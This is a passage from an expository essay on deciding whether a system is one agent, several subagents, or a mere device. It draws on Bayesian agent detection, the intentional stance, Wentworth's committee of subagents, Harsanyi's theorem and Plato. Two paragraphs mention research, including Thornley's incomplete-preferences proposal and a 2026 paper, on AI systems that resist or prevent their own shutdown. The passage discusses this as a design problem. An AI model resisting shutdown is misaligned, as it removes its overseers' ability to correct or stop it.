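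If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so a stone is easier to describe as a device. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally long. A neural network that plays go may react only to the current position, without looking ahead. But to describe it as a device, we would have to list an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short.

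To calculate the probability that a system is an agent, we first work out how probable each device hypothesis makes the behaviour we have seen. We multiply each result by the weight we gave that hypothesis beforehand and add them up, which gives a total D. We do the same for the agent hypotheses and get a total A. If we thought at the start that the system was equally likely to be either, then

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

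In the most general version, a device that takes ℓ bits to describe gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. If the device gives the observed behaviour a probability of q, it adds 2^(−ℓ) × q to the total. The negative base-2 logarithm of that product is ℓ + log₂(1/q) bits, the length of the description plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes. Orseau and colleagues are therefore adding the same two quantities as Dennett, in another form.

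They tried the method on a yellow triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its own last move and to whatever was in front of it, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ devices. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal. The table gives each class's score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the class assigns to the triangle's path. A lower score is better, and a difference of 7 means odds of about 1,100 to one.

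| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Changes balloons on the way, agent has one fixed goal | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Changes balloons on the way, agent may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 |

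These results mostly agree with common sense. The triangle that took almost twice as many steps as it needed still counts as an agent, because a device would be unlikely to reach the blue balloon at all. But the classes limit what the calculation can find. The triangle that turned at walls might have wanted to avoid them, but no agent on the list had that goal. Neither class describes the triangle that moved at random well, but the calculation has no third option, so it gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device.

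### Adding a class for several agents

One could add a third class, in which each hypothesis says how many subagents there are, what each one wants, what each one can observe, and how their wishes combine into a single action. If S is the total for this class, and all three classes start out equally likely, then

P(several agents | behaviour) = S / (A + D + S).

The comparison can start with the last two rows of the table. The triangle set off toward one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. Describing the triangle as an agent with a fixed goal explains this worse than describing it as a device. Orseau and colleagues therefore allowed the agent to change its goal, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, so changes become less likely over time. A change at step 20, for example, adds about 4.4 to the score, because the change was improbable and the new goal could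 have been any of four. Allowing changes still improved the agent's score overall, lowering it by about 62.

They describe this triangle as one agent that changed its mind. But the same calculation would apply to four subagents, each after a different balloon, who take control at random. If S contained only subagents who take turns, it would always equal the total for one agent who switches goals. The woman with the alarm clock presents the same problem. We can save bits by saying that the sleeper takes over at six every morning, instead of encoding an improbable change each day, but we save just as many by saying that one woman prefers sleep from six onward. The several-agent class gives different probabilities only if its subagents do more than take turns, for example if they can veto each other's plans or know different things.

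### Counting bits for Aunt Vera

The count can mislead, as an example shows. Aunt Vera, the newspaper columnist who may be one writer or two, answers 100 letters on each of several subjects. Each answer recommends either a cheap option or a pleasant one, and she recommends each kind 50 times per subject. She recommends the cheap option on odd dates and the pleasant one on even dates, with exceptions 5% of the time. Listing all her answers would take 100 bits per subject, while listing only the exceptions takes 28.6 bits by the formula for the dots.

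The description lengths here are assumed for illustration. A reader who believes in one writer needs a separate clause for each subject, such as "on weddings, cheap on odd dates and pleasant on even ones", and each clause takes 30 bits. A reader who believes in two writers says that a thrifty one works on odd dates and a pleasure-loving one on even dates. This takes 60 bits, but she says it only once because it covers every subject.

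| Number of subjects | One writer, a clause for each subject | Two writers with general goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6 bits | 88.6 bits |
| 2 | 117.2 bits | 117.2 bits |
| 3 | 175.8 bits | 145.8 bits |
| 10 | 586 bits | 346 bits |

The two descriptions are equally long when there are two subjects, and the two-writer description is shorter from the third subject on. If the descriptions started out equally likely for their length, a 30-bit advantage would mean odds of about a billion to one, which looks like overwhelming evidence for a second writer.

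But a defender of the single writer can say that Vera is thrifty about everything on odd dates and pleasure-loving about everything on even dates. On the same assumptions, this description also takes 60 bits once, plus 28.6 bits of exceptions per subject, so it is as short as the two-writer description however many subjects we add. The two-writer description was shorter than the earlier single-writer one because it used more general goals, but a single writer can have general goals too.

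Changing the assumed lengths would not affect the comparison much. If general goals took 100 bits to state instead of 60, the two-writer description would become shorter than the clause-by-clause one at four subjects instead of three, and the description of a single writer with general goals would still be about as short. "Two writers" may be a few bits shorter or longer than "one writer whose tastes depend on the date", depending on the language in which we state them.

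If we allow every possible program, more data can't give either description a lead that grows forever. Orseau and colleagues point out that a device can imitate any agent by including a program that works out what agents do, which adds only a fixed length. A one-agent description could likewise include a program that works out what a committee would do. We can weaken this argument by also penalising programs that take a long time to run, but Orseau and colleagues worry that everything will then look like an agent, because their method doesn't penalise the time agents spend planning. They suggest doubling the penalty on the length of a goal to compensate. That may be reasonable, but the answer then partly depends on how heavily we chose to penalise each side.

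To decide between one writer and two, we need the evidence about the parts that the discriminating predictions call for. If only the odd-date columns drop the savings bank after the phone call about its closure, the defender of one writer must add that Vera forgets the call on even dates. If the same thing happens with every piece of news, he can shorten his description by saying that on odd dates she uses only what she learned on odd dates, and likewise for even dates. His single writer then has two sets of goals and two separate memories, so his description predicts the same columns as the two-writer description and differs from it only in name. A visit to the newspaper's office might still settle how many people are paid to write the column.

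### A goal for every behaviour

The comparison of lengths matters because almost any behaviour fits some goal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider an observer who knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer attributes to the system a belief about its surroundings and the goal of making some event, called success, happen at least once. They allow the attribution if the system's behaviour would give it the best possible chance of success in the surroundings it supposedly believes in, whatever its real surroundings are.

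McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one interpretation that gives it beliefs and a goal, and that most have many. For example, we can always say that a deterministic system believes it must act exactly as it does or lose all hope of success. This extends Dennett's lectern example to systems with inputs and outputs. They suspect that such an attribution will rarely if ever be useful, but it shows that being able to find a goal for a system is not evidence that the system is an agent.

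Even among sensible attributions, more than one can fit the same behaviour. In one of their examples, a system has a 90% chance of succeeding at the first step and entering situation X. Otherwise it fails and enters situation Y. It can't tell which situation it is in. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. Since a second success is worth nothing to the system, it should choose B. An observer who starts watching at this point could explain that choice by saying either that the system knows X is more likely but doesn't care about succeeding twice, or that it is sure it is in Y.

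McGregor, timorl and Virgo's companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether anyone can in principle tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues try to do. The challenge is serious, but it doesn't defeat Orseau and colleagues' method, which considers how much weight the goals that fit had beforehand. A goal that merely copies out the whole behaviour is very long, so it gets very little weight. In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing only four goals. If they had allowed every goal and weighted them all equally, even a triangle running in circles would have had a goal that fitted it perfectly. McGregor and colleagues admit that their own framework provides no way to judge which attributions are better. It also covers only one agent and its environment, and they leave several interacting systems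 to later work. Adding subagents would presumably make the problem worse, since each could have a goal tailored to its behaviour.

### Why the number of agents depends on who is watching the coins

McGregor and colleagues also show that a belief and a goal can single out one behaviour as the best exactly when that behaviour involves no randomness. A random mixture of plans can't be the only best behaviour, because some fixed plan always does at least as well. The pair of coin-tossing players had no goal for the same reason.

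The model of the two players allows beliefs in which the rest of the world responds to the choice. When there is nothing outside to respond, the condition for having a goal is geometrical. If each possible choice is drawn as a point whose position gives the probability of each outcome, the choice made must be a corner of the shape these points form. Choosing heads for both coins meets this condition, but tossing both coins does not, because it is at the exact centre.

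By this standard, a single player tossing a coin alone in a room has no goal either. We could credit each player with a goal only because the other player might guess what he was going to do. Suppose a third person tries to guess both coins, and the pair wants her to be wrong. She can foresee any side the pair picks. If they choose a side for each coin, she is always right. If they toss one coin, she is right half the time, and if they toss both, she is right a quarter of the time. Tossing both is then the only best choice for the pair, so we can credit the pair with a goal, even though the players are doing just what they did before and only their surroundings have changed.

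An agent with a bad memory can also sometimes do best only by acting randomly. In an example from game theory, an absent-minded driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His best strategy is to toss a coin at each exit, which gives him a one in four chance of getting it right. McGregor and colleagues suspect that taking such limits into account will help separate good attributions from silly ones. That seems promising for subagents, because a real part of a mind would presumably know and remember less than the whole.

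### Choosing the boundary

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that whether a system is an agent always depends on a frame of reference, meaning a set of prior decisions about how to describe it. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to its inputs. They argue that each of these properties depends on a decision that the system itself does not settle.

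To compare the two descriptions, we first have to decide where an agent's boundary lies. When a person feels her way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings. Similarly, programmers can count a learning program's random number generator and all the layers of its neural network as the agent, or only the last few layers. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we use to describe causes. We can say that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so, so we need a further principle to rule out meaningless goals. A fixed rule that gives a different output for each input is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

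When we count agents, the boundary matters most. We can draw it around Vera's column or around each writer. If our variables record only what the newspaper printed, we can't state that one writer went on holiday and the other did not. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they give neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof.

Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong. Anyone may choose to treat the column as the work of two writers, but that choice doesn't determine whether the odd-date columns will drop the savings bank. This is close to Dennett's position that taking the intentional stance is optional, while its success is an objective fact. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose between frames by how well they predict or explain. For that comparison to be fair, both frames must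 be used to predict the same things. Someone who divides Vera in two and predicts who will answer the telephone has made an extra prediction, but she hasn't yet shown that she predicts the columns any better.

### Finding beliefs in the machinery

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) propose checking whether what goes on inside a system is consistent with the beliefs we attribute to it, as an alternative to comparing predictions. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of acting under uncertainty about hidden facts.) They match each internal state with a belief, which need not be true. When an input changes the state, the new state must match the belief obtained by applying Bayes' theorem to the old belief and the input. The system must also take the action that is best for its goal according to its current belief.

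For example, suppose it rains four days out of five in the wet season and one day out of five in the dry season. A machine has a counter that starts at 0, goes up by one on a rainy day and down by one on a dry day. We can interpret a reading of n as the belief that the odds are 4ⁿ to 1 in favour of the wet season. After two rainy days the counter reads 2 and the odds are 16 to 1. A dry day then lowers the reading to 1 and the odds to 4 to 1, as Bayes' theorem requires. If the machine raises a flag whenever the counter is above 0, we can add that it wants to signal the wet season correctly. If the counter jumped back to 0 every time it reached 3, this interpretation would fail, even if we had not yet seen the machine raise a flag at the wrong time.

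We could extend the method to subagents by looking for separate beliefs in separate parts. Suppose a machine has two such counters, one connected to a rain gauge on the roof and the other to a gauge in a garden a few miles away, and each controls its own flag. The roof counter reads 2 and the garden counter reads −1. If the season is the same in both places and the gauges are independent, an agent who knew both readings should put the odds of the wet season at 4 to 1 and raise both flags. If the machine raises only the roof flag, it is behaving like two agents who have not shared their readings. Someone could still describe it as a single agent by giving it an odd goal that treats the flags differently. But if we connect the counters and the garden flag then goes up, we have also learned how to change what the machine does.

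This approach requires us to know how the system works inside, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption. It also requires the beliefs to follow Bayes' theorem exactly, which is probably true of few parts of an animal.

### The flock and its birds

Simulations are convenient for comparing a group with its members, because researchers can record everything each member does. Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025), in *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, simulated 100 birds on a ten-by-ten grid. Each bird faces one of four directions and works out where to head by observing its neighbours. They built the birds with active inference, a theory that Kulveit finds promising for describing wholes and their parts. No bird has a model of the flock, but over time the birds line up with one another.

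Maisto and colleagues first looked for a boundary around the flock, using a Markov blanket. This is a set of variables between the inside of a system and the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, the inside gives no further information about the outside. In the simulation, some birds formed the inside of the flock, others around them formed the blanket, and the rest were outside. Maisto and colleagues conclude that the flock is an agent, as each bird is. That seems too quick, because a wall can separate the air in a room from the air outside in the same statistical sense, and nobody considers the room an agent.

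They then let a predator appear at a random place at step 5, when the birds had barely begun to line up, and again at step 35, when a large flock had formed. Birds that sensed it became stressed and fled in random directions, and the stress spread to their neighbours. The second predator broke up the birds' alignment faster than the first, although the rule for spreading stress was the same. Maisto and colleagues suggest that information may travel more efficiently through a flock. Another possible explanation is that the birds were still lining up at step 5, which would have hidden the first effects of the stress, while at step 35 they were much more aligned, so their alignment could fall further.

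Their main result concerns synergistic information, which two sources give together but neither gives alone. Suppose a friend hides a key in one of two drawers and tosses a coin. She tells Ann how the coin landed. If it landed heads, she tells Bob the right drawer, and if tails, the wrong one. Ann knows nothing about where the key is, and Bob doesn't know whether to believe what he heard, but together they can find it.

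Maisto and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times and measured the information each of the 4,950 pairs of birds carried about which quarter of the grid the predator had appeared in. Averaged over all pairs, single birds carried no significant information about either predator, while pairs carried significant synergistic information about the second predator but not the first. Immediate neighbours carried some synergistic information about both predators, birds three or five squares apart carried it only about the second, and birds seven squares apart carried none about either. So the synergistic information had spread farther once the flock had formed.

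This is good evidence that one can learn something from the birds together that one can't learn from them separately, but weaker evidence that the flock knows it. If Ann and Bob never speak, the information is there but nobody can use it to find the key. Maisto and colleagues could combine the birds' states because they had recorded them all. To show that the flock uses the information, they would have to find something the flock does that depends on where the predator was, such as moving away from it as a group, but in this simulation the birds scatter at random.

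They also did not test whether treating the flock as an agent predicts anything better than treating the birds as agents. They wrote the rules for the birds, so a description at that level already accounts for everything that happens, apart from chance. The flock is in the same position as the chess player in the Game of Life. To justify describing the flock as an agent, someone would have to predict what it does next from a goal and a few facts about the whole flock, with much less work than following 100 birds.

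## When do a system's preferences need a committee to represent them?

We can predict a flock or a firm from its goals only if the group as a whole has goals, and it may have none even if each of its members does. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that some systems have preferences that a committee can have but a single textbook agent cannot. His argument depends on the difference between liking two things equally and being unwilling to exchange either for the other.

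### Refusing to swap

An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. An indifferent agent will swap either option for the other as long as it loses nothing by swapping, and adding a small bonus to one option is enough to make the agent choose it. An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. It may then keep whichever option it already has, even if offered a small bonus to switch.

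We can test for incompleteness by improving one option slightly. Suppose a woman won't swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, or a pepperoni one for a mushroom one. We then offer her a pizza with a little extra pepperoni, which she prefers to the ordinary pepperoni one. If she was indifferent between the first two, she should now swap the mushroom pizza for the new one. If she still won't swap either way, her preferences look incomplete. This inference assumes that someone who likes two pizzas equally will rank them alike against a third. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly which assumptions about rationality the test needs.

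### Two members and twelve swaps

Wentworth imagines a committee whose two members must both agree before it exchanges one pizza for another. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. We can give each pizza a pair of numbers, called utilities, for how much each member likes it, with the pepperoni member's number first. A member vetoes any swap that would lower his number.

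| The committee has | Offered plain | Offered pepperoni | Offered mushroom | Offered both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (0, 0) | – | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Pepperoni (1, 0) | Pepperoni member vetoes | – | Pepperoni member vetoes | Accepts |
| Mushroom (0, 1) | Mushroom member vetoes | Mushroom member vetoes | – | Accepts |
| Both (1, 1) | Both members veto | Mushroom member vetoes | Pepperoni member vetoes | – |

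The committee accepts five of the twelve swaps. No series of these swaps leads back to where it began, so nobody can make money by trading the committee in a circle. Yet it has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom, and will keep whichever it has.

A single agent who values these four pizzas at 0, 1, 1 and 2, and swaps only when she gains something, makes the same twelve choices as the committee, so these preferences don't require one. A single agent can't match the committee once we add a pizza with extra pepperoni, worth (1.2, 0). The committee will exchange ordinary pepperoni for extra pepperoni, but it won't exchange either for mushroom, or mushroom for either. To make the same choices, a single agent would have to value mushroom exactly as much as ordinary pepperoni and exactly as much as extra pepperoni, while valuing extra pepperoni more than ordinary, which is impossible. Wentworth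 and David Lorell later called preferences with this pattern, in which the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between either of them and C, "strongly incomplete".

### How large must the committee be?

According to Wentworth, a committee of this kind can reproduce any preferences that contain no cycles. The committee has one member for each ranking of the options that agrees with all the swaps the system accepts, so every member approves those swaps. If the system refuses to give up A for B, at least one of the rankings puts A above B, and the member with that ranking vetoes the swap.

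That committee is usually much larger than necessary. The order dimension of a set of preferences is the size of the smallest committee that can represent them. It is one for a simple ranking from best to worst, and two for the pizzas.

With three toppings, the committee needs three members. Suppose a system always accepts an additional topping and never gives up one that it has. It won't exchange a pepperoni pizza for one with mushrooms and olives, so some member must prefer pepperoni alone. The same member can't also prefer mushrooms alone to pepperoni and olives. No member objects to an extra topping, so he likes mushrooms and olives at least as much as mushrooms alone, and must therefore prefer pepperoni alone to mushrooms alone. By the same reasoning, the second preference would make him prefer mushrooms alone to pepperoni alone, which is a contradiction. Each topping therefore needs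 a different member to defend it, and ten toppings would need ten members.

Order dimension does not count the people in the room. A hundred members with identical tastes have an order dimension of one.

Wentworth's result requires preferences without cycles, so a committee with vetoes can't explain someone who keeps paying a penny to switch from pepperoni to mushroom, then to olives, then back to pepperoni. Describing a system as such a committee can therefore be wrong, whereas Kalai and colleagues' model, in which selves take turns, can fit any choices. Wentworth's result also requires finitely many options, because otherwise the committee may need infinitely many members.

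The result also assumes there is no uncertainty, and Wentworth calls extending it to uncertain choices a wide-open problem. One difficulty is that the outcome can depend on when the members vote. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes contains the pepperoni pizza and which the mushroom, and somebody adds a pound for the committee to the left-hand box. Before the boxes are opened, each member has an even chance of getting his favourite topping from either box, so both vote for the one with the pound. But if they held the right-hand box and knew what was in it, the member whose favourite it contained would veto an exchange. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that a rational agent must take the box with the pound in such cases, against philosophers who would permit either choice because neither box is sure to contain something worse.

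### Markets and hidden wealth

Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Suppose Ann always keeps a fifth of her wealth in shares, and Bob keeps four fifths of his. If they have £100 each, they want £100 worth of shares between them. If earlier trades have moved £50 from Bob to Ann, they want only £70 worth (£30 for her and £40 for him), although prices and their total wealth are the same as before. Someone who sees only prices and totals will see the market make different choices in apparently identical circumstances. Its choices also depend on earlier trades, because those determined who owns what. Economists say that such a market has no representative agent, meaning a single agent whose preferences would produce the market's choices.

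Wentworth deals with this by splitting one visible situation into several. If a traveller prefers New York to Boston when she has come from Washington, but Boston to New York when she has come from Philadelphia, we can treat "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as different options, which she can't exchange for each other. Similarly, the market can't choose between two distributions of wealth, because Bob won't give Ann £50 for nothing. Its preferences over these fuller descriptions are incomplete, and the traders are the committee that represents them.

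The traveller's preferences depend on her path, but she is one person who remembers where she has been, so path dependence alone is not evidence of several agents. Describing the market as a committee is convincing because we can find Ann and Bob, ask them what they want and check their accounts.

### When a group behaves as one agent

The economist John Harsanyi had already shown in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, that some groups do behave as one agent. His theorem concerns lotteries, which give each outcome with some probability. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Harsanyi's conditions are that:

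1. each member has complete preferences over lotteries and always chooses the one with the highest expected utility;
2. the group also chooses as if it had a utility function of its own and maximised its expected value;
3. the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, and is indifferent whenever they all are.

The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In the pizza example, a coin toss between the pizza with both toppings and the plain one gives each member an expected utility of 0.5, and so does a coin toss between the pepperoni pizza and the mushroom one. Each member is indifferent between the two tosses, so the group must be too. If the plain pizza has a utility of 0 for the group, then the group's utility for the pizza with both toppings must equal the sum of its utilities for the pepperoni and mushroom pizzas.

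Harsanyi's conditions do not determine the weights, and *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* points out that the original theorem lets some people count for more than others. Suppose the pepperoni member has a weight of 0.6 and the mushroom member 0.4. The group values plain at 0, mushroom at 0.4, pepperoni at 0.6 and both at 1. It would trade mushroom for pepperoni, which the committee with vetoes refused to do. It would also trade mushroom, but not pepperoni, for a coin toss between both toppings and none, because the toss is worth 0.5. One person who likes pepperoni one and a half times as much as mushrooms would make the same choices, so nobody could tell from the choices that the group had two members.

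Vetoes break this equivalence because they leave the group without complete preferences, so it fails Harsanyi's second condition.

A group also stops behaving like a single agent with fixed tastes if its members' weights shift. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 on Monday but 0.4 and 0.6 on Tuesday, the group will pay a little to exchange mushroom for pepperoni and then pay again to change back. But a single agent whose tastes changed overnight would do the same, which is the difficulty with the woman and her alarm clock.

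The one-agent description can fail when members have different beliefs, even if their weights stay fixed. Suppose a shop sells only one kind of pizza today. The pepperoni member is 90% sure that it is pepperoni, and the mushroom member is 90% sure that it is mushroom, so each expects a utility of 0.9 from going there. At home they have a small pizza with both toppings, worth 0.7 to each of them, so they both vote for the shop. A single agent with weights of 0.6 for pepperoni and 0.4 for mushroom values the small pizza at 0.7 and the shop at 0.6 at most, so she stays at home whatever she believes about the shop. We could give her weights of 0.9 and 0.1 instead to explain the group's choice, but then she should also give up mushroom for a coin toss between pepperoni and nothing, and we can check whether the group does.

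### Why the members might make a deal

A committee with vetoes can't lose money through a cycle of trades, but it can miss opportunities. Nate Soares, another AI alignment researcher, draws this distinction in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. He concedes that a system nobody can pump money out of need not have a utility function. For that conclusion to follow, the system must also not pass up free money.

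Soares convinced Wentworth that his committee does pass it up. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell withdraw the earlier claim that there is nothing wrong with incomplete preferences, and argue that the members would gain by agreeing to complete them. They imagine themselves sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
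| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If each gives up his veto, they can go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni, and each ends up one point better off.

The deal may be bad if one kind of offer is much more common than the other. Suppose that in a typical year they have 20 chances to exchange mushroom for anchovy and 60 to exchange anchovy for pepperoni, on different evenings. If both give up their vetoes, David gains 2 points on 20 evenings and loses 1 point on 60, so he is 20 points worse off. Wentworth and Lorell propose randomising. If David gives up his veto with a probability of one third, the two exchanges should happen equally often, 20 times each. On average, they then eat anchovy as often as before, mushroom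 20 fewer times and pepperoni 20 more times, and each gains 20 points.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that some deal of this kind exists whenever preferences are strongly incomplete. Preferences that are not strongly incomplete can be represented by a single utility function, as with the four original pizzas. So a committee that keeps making deals until none are worth making will end up as one agent. Wentworth and Lorell tease economists who think markets have no representative agent, arguing that anyone who could arrange the missing contracts should be able to charge for it.

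Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch, and it relies on several assumptions. John and David must agree about how likely each offer is, or they may find no probabilities that suit them both. They must also be able to make the deal easily and keep to it. One commenter cites a theorem in economics that traders with private information can't always reach an efficient bargain. People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2024), in *More is Less*, note that contracts often omit events that the parties could easily have foreseen and described, and argue that the cost of writing them down can't fully explain this. Another commenter observes that some exchanges are irreversible. If two people on a sinking ship each want the last place in the lifeboat, neither will give up his veto in return for a better place later.

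For these reasons, real committees will probably complete their preferences only partly. A market with lawyers and enforceable contracts should behave more like a single agent than a market without them.

### Can one agent keep its preferences incomplete?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied to Wentworth and Lorell that an agent can avoid the loss without completing its preferences. This mattered to him because he had proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. In his view, Wentworth and Lorell's committee loses out because it considers each trade separately. He suggests the Caprice Rule, under which an agent never follows a series of trades if another available series would end in something at least as good by every one of its utility functions and better by at least one. The agent can choose freely among the remaining series.

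Suppose the agent has mushroom and knows that it can trade it for anchovy and then trade anchovy for pepperoni. Pepperoni beats mushroom on both John's and David's scales, so the rule forbids keeping the mushroom. Neither anchovy nor pepperoni beats the other, so the agent may stop at either. If it didn't know about the second trade, it might keep the mushroom, but then it would never learn what it had missed and would have no reason to change its preferences.

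Wentworth objected that agents can think about the future without knowing which offers will come. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a lottery and apply the same rule, so it will still never choose anything it considers worse than an alternative. He conceded that a designer who looks further ahead than the agent might complete its preferences.

The Caprice Rule suits one agent with two scales of value better than it suits two people. An agent who follows it may stop at anchovy every time. John wouldn't agree to that, because anchovy is worse for him than the mushroom he started with. He would accept the first exchange only if they went on to pepperoni at least half the time. So if we could repeat the offers often enough, we might be able to tell an agent that chooses capriciously from two members who have made a deal.

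Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supported Thornley's side with proofs. It built on Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), which argued that rationality does not require complete preferences. Petersen's agent looks ahead, discards any plan that is worse than another available plan, and picks freely among the rest. He proves that it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain. Unforeseen options can later take away its freedom in some choices, but never in all of them. If the options fall into groups and the agent can compare any two within a group but none across groups, it stays free to choose among the best options from each group.

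Wentworth was not persuaded, arguing that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen's example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off toward the water, we can predict that it will get there. Petersen doesn't count this as completing its preferences, because it could just as well have chosen the hay. Both are right about what they are predicting. A single preference for water is enough to explain what we see one mule do on one afternoon, but to predict what it will do tomorrow, or whether a slightly bigger bucket would make it more likely to choose water, we need to know that it can't compare the two.

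The argument has continued because it bears on AI. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sides with incompleteness. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the assumptions behind Thornley's results about when agents will prevent their own shutdown, and notes that other writers reject several of them, including the assumption that preferences do not depend on which other options are available. The diner who orders steak only when the restaurant also serves frog's legs violates this assumption, and neither the pizza committee nor Harsanyi's group could choose as he does.

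### What a representation leaves open

Wentworth thinks his result gives a theoretical basis for the idea that people contain many subagents negotiating with one another. He would bet that a complete scan of a human brain would reveal several optimisers with different goals rather than one. But his theorem shows only that a committee could make the same choices as a person with incomplete preferences. Lucius Bushnaq makes the equivalent point about single agents, that the theorems of decision theory don't require a system to represent its preferences anywhere in its actual decision process.

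The same choices can also come from different committees. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats a neural network as a pool of subagents that each assign probabilities to the possible outputs. The pool multiplies these probabilities. If we treat the logarithm of a probability as a utility, multiplying probabilities amounts to adding utilities, as Harsanyi's group does. If one of two equally weighted subagents gives "yes" a probability of 80% and the other gives it 20%, the pool gives it 50%. Two subagents that each gave it 50% would produce the same result, and a network with no subagents could too.

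The most obvious alternative to the pizza committee is a single agent who favours the status quo. Suppose she values ordinary pepperoni and mushroom at 1 each and extra pepperoni at 1.2. Suppose also that she requires a gain of at least 0.5 to change toppings, but no minimum gain to take more of the same one. Like the committee, she refuses to exchange mushroom for either kind of pepperoni but accepts extra pepperoni in place of ordinary.

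We can tell the single agent from the committee by raising the offer. If we offer ten pepperoni pizzas for one mushroom pizza, the single agent should accept, but the mushroom member still gains nothing and will veto the exchange. Most people would surely take the ten pizzas, which counts against a committee whose members each have an absolute veto. A defender of the committee might reply that the pepperoni member won the mushroom member's consent by promising him the next choice of topping. That is possible, but such deals make a committee behave like one agent, and we would want some evidence of the promise, such as a mushroom pizza the following week.

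Even someone who refuses at any price may be a single agent with two values, such as loyalty and money, who won't give up any of one for any amount of the other. Calling each value a subagent wouldn't help us predict anything new unless the subagents also had separate information or resources, as Ann and Bob do.

The veto is only a hypothesis about how parts of a mind interact. A commenter on *Why Subagents?* suggests that people with weak self-control look more like subagents in a tug-of-war. That description fits the woman with the alarm clock better than vetoes do. If her planner and her sleeper both had vetoes, the sleeper would have stopped her from setting the alarm, and the planner would have stopped her from switching it off.

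## Is a person in conflict with themselves better described as several agents?

The woman with the alarm clock may still think she ought to get up as she reaches for the button. In that case, the conflict is between two motives she has at the same moment, rather than between what she wanted at eleven and what she wants at six. Philosophers first divided the mind to explain conflicts of this kind.

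### The thirsty man and the branch in the park

In Book IV of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates starts from the principle that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same object. If a man stands still while waving his arms, we should say that one part of him is at rest and another is moving. Similarly, when people are thirsty but refuse to drink, something in them pulls toward the drink and something pulls away from it. Socrates concludes that these opposite pulls must belong to different parts, which he calls appetite and reason. He adds a third part, spirit, because of a man named Leontius, who longed to look at some corpses, was furious with himself for it, and then ran up to them cursing his own eyes.

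The principle allows one thing to have opposite properties in different respects, and this seems enough to explain the thirsty man's conflict. He wants the water because it would quench his thirst and refuses it because it would make him ill, and one person can have both reasons. If every pair of opposed desires required two parts, even someone choosing between soup and salad would need a separate appetite for each.

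The philosopher Donald Davidson (1982), in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, agreed that competing desires do not divide a mind, but he thought that irrationality does. He borrowed an example from Freud. A man stumbles on a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the way home he realises that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off his tram, goes back and returns it to the path. Davidson supposes that the man also thinks, all things considered, that he has better reasons to stay on the tram than to go back.

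According to Davidson, this is irrational because the man also holds a principle that he should do whatever he judges best. His desire to move the branch was one of the considerations he weighed, and he found it the weaker. The desire also causes him to ignore his principle, but it isn't a reason to ignore it, because wanting to move a branch is no argument against acting on one's best judgement.

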